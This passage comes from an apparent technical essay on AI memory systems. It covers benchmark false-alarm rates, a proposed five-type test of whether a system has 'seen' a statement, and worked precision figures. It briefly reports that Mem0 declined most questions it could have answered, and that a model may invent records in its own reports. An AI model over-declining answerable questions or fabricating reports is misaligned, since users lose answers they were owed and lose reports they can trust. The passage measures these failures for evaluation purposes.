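| BM25 (keyword search) | 3.4 | 76.7 | 20.3 | 32.0 |
| HippoRAG-v2 (graph-based search) | 5.2 | 80.2 | 11.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B with the full history in its prompt | 10.4 | 88.6 | 8.4 | 27.9 |

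Of the 13 systems, Mem0 had the fewest false alarms and Qwen had the most. But Mem0 also declined most questions with a false premise, even though the user's history contradicted the premise, and it correctly answered fewer than a quarter of the questions about real facts. Its low false-alarm rate is therefore partly due to a general tendency to decline.

Spencer tested five memory systems on simulated histories of up to nine weeks and found the opposite tendency in the most accurate one. That system gave a specific wrong answer to 12.8% of all questions and declined to answer only 8 of 972. The 12.8% covers every type of question, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

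### A test with five kinds of item

These benchmarks mostly test whether an agent gives the right answer, which mixes the seen-before question with other abilities. A fair test would ask whether the system has a record of a particular statement. Suppose the store contains "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". The test would need five types of item:

| Item | Example | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
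| Seen verbatim | The stored sentence | Seen |
| Seen in paraphrase | "Forger's date of birth is 2/10/96" | Seen |
| Unseen but derivable | "Forger turned 30 in October 2026" | Inferred |
| Unseen near miss | "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 12, 1996" | Not seen |
| Unseen and unrelated | A birth date for someone who isn't in the store | Not seen |

Each type exposes a different weakness. An exact search would fail on the paraphrase, a loose embedding search would fail on the near miss, and a model that relies on plausibility might report that it had seen the derivable statement. An average over all five types could hide any of these failures, so the results should give a separate rate for each type.

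The testers should invent the people and choose at random which statements to store, so that seen and unseen statements don't differ in style or date. Some stored statements should be false in the invented world and some unseen ones true, or a system could do well by judging whether a statement is true instead of whether it has seen it. The system should also judge each statement alone, because if it sees a statement beside a near miss, familiarity can be enough to choose between them.

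A test also needs many unseen items. One system made no mistakes on the 14 separate questions in Spencer's test of misleading emails, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 19%. Showing that a false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 unseen items with no false alarms, and a test would need that many near misses, not counting other unseen items.

Finally, the testers should record whether the system searched, what it found and what it reported, so that they can tell which step failed.

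### What a "seen" verdict is worth

Small failures at each step add up. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about facts in the store, and the system succeeds 90% of the time at each step. It searches for 900 of the facts, correctly recognizes the record for 810 of those, and faithfully reports 729, so its hit rate is about 73%. This assumes that a failure at one step doesn't make failures at the others more likely, and that every failure ends in a report of "no record".

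Now suppose some of the 1,000 questions are about unseen facts. The next table shows how often the system would be right when it labels a fact "seen", at false-alarm rates of 1% and 10%, which are close to the lowest and highest in MemTrace.

| Unseen facts among 1,000 questions | "Seen" verdicts that are right, 1% false alarms | "Seen" verdicts that are right, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | 98.5% |
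| 500 | 98.6% | 87.9% |
| 900 | 89.0% | 44.8% |
| 990 | 42.4% | 6.9% |

With 900 unseen facts and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the system would produce about 73 hits and 90 false alarms. The same system can therefore be trustworthy for a user who asks mostly about past conversations and nearly useless for one who checks a long list of guesses. A "no record" verdict is less reliable when most of the facts are in the store. With only 100 unseen facts and 1% false alarms, the system would report "no record" for 99 of them but also for 244 facts in the store, so that verdict would be right 29% of the time.

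Developers can largely fix two of the three steps with ordinary software, by always searching when someone asks whether the system has seen something before and by computing the report from the search result. In this example, that would raise the hit rate from 73% to 90%. But it would not usually make a "seen" verdict more trustworthy, because the extra searches and faithful reports would increase false matches in the same proportion as hits. The verdict would become more trustworthy if the model had been inventing records when it wrote its own reports, because computed reports would eliminate those false alarms. Reducing the remaining false alarms requires a better way to tell a matching record from a similar one.
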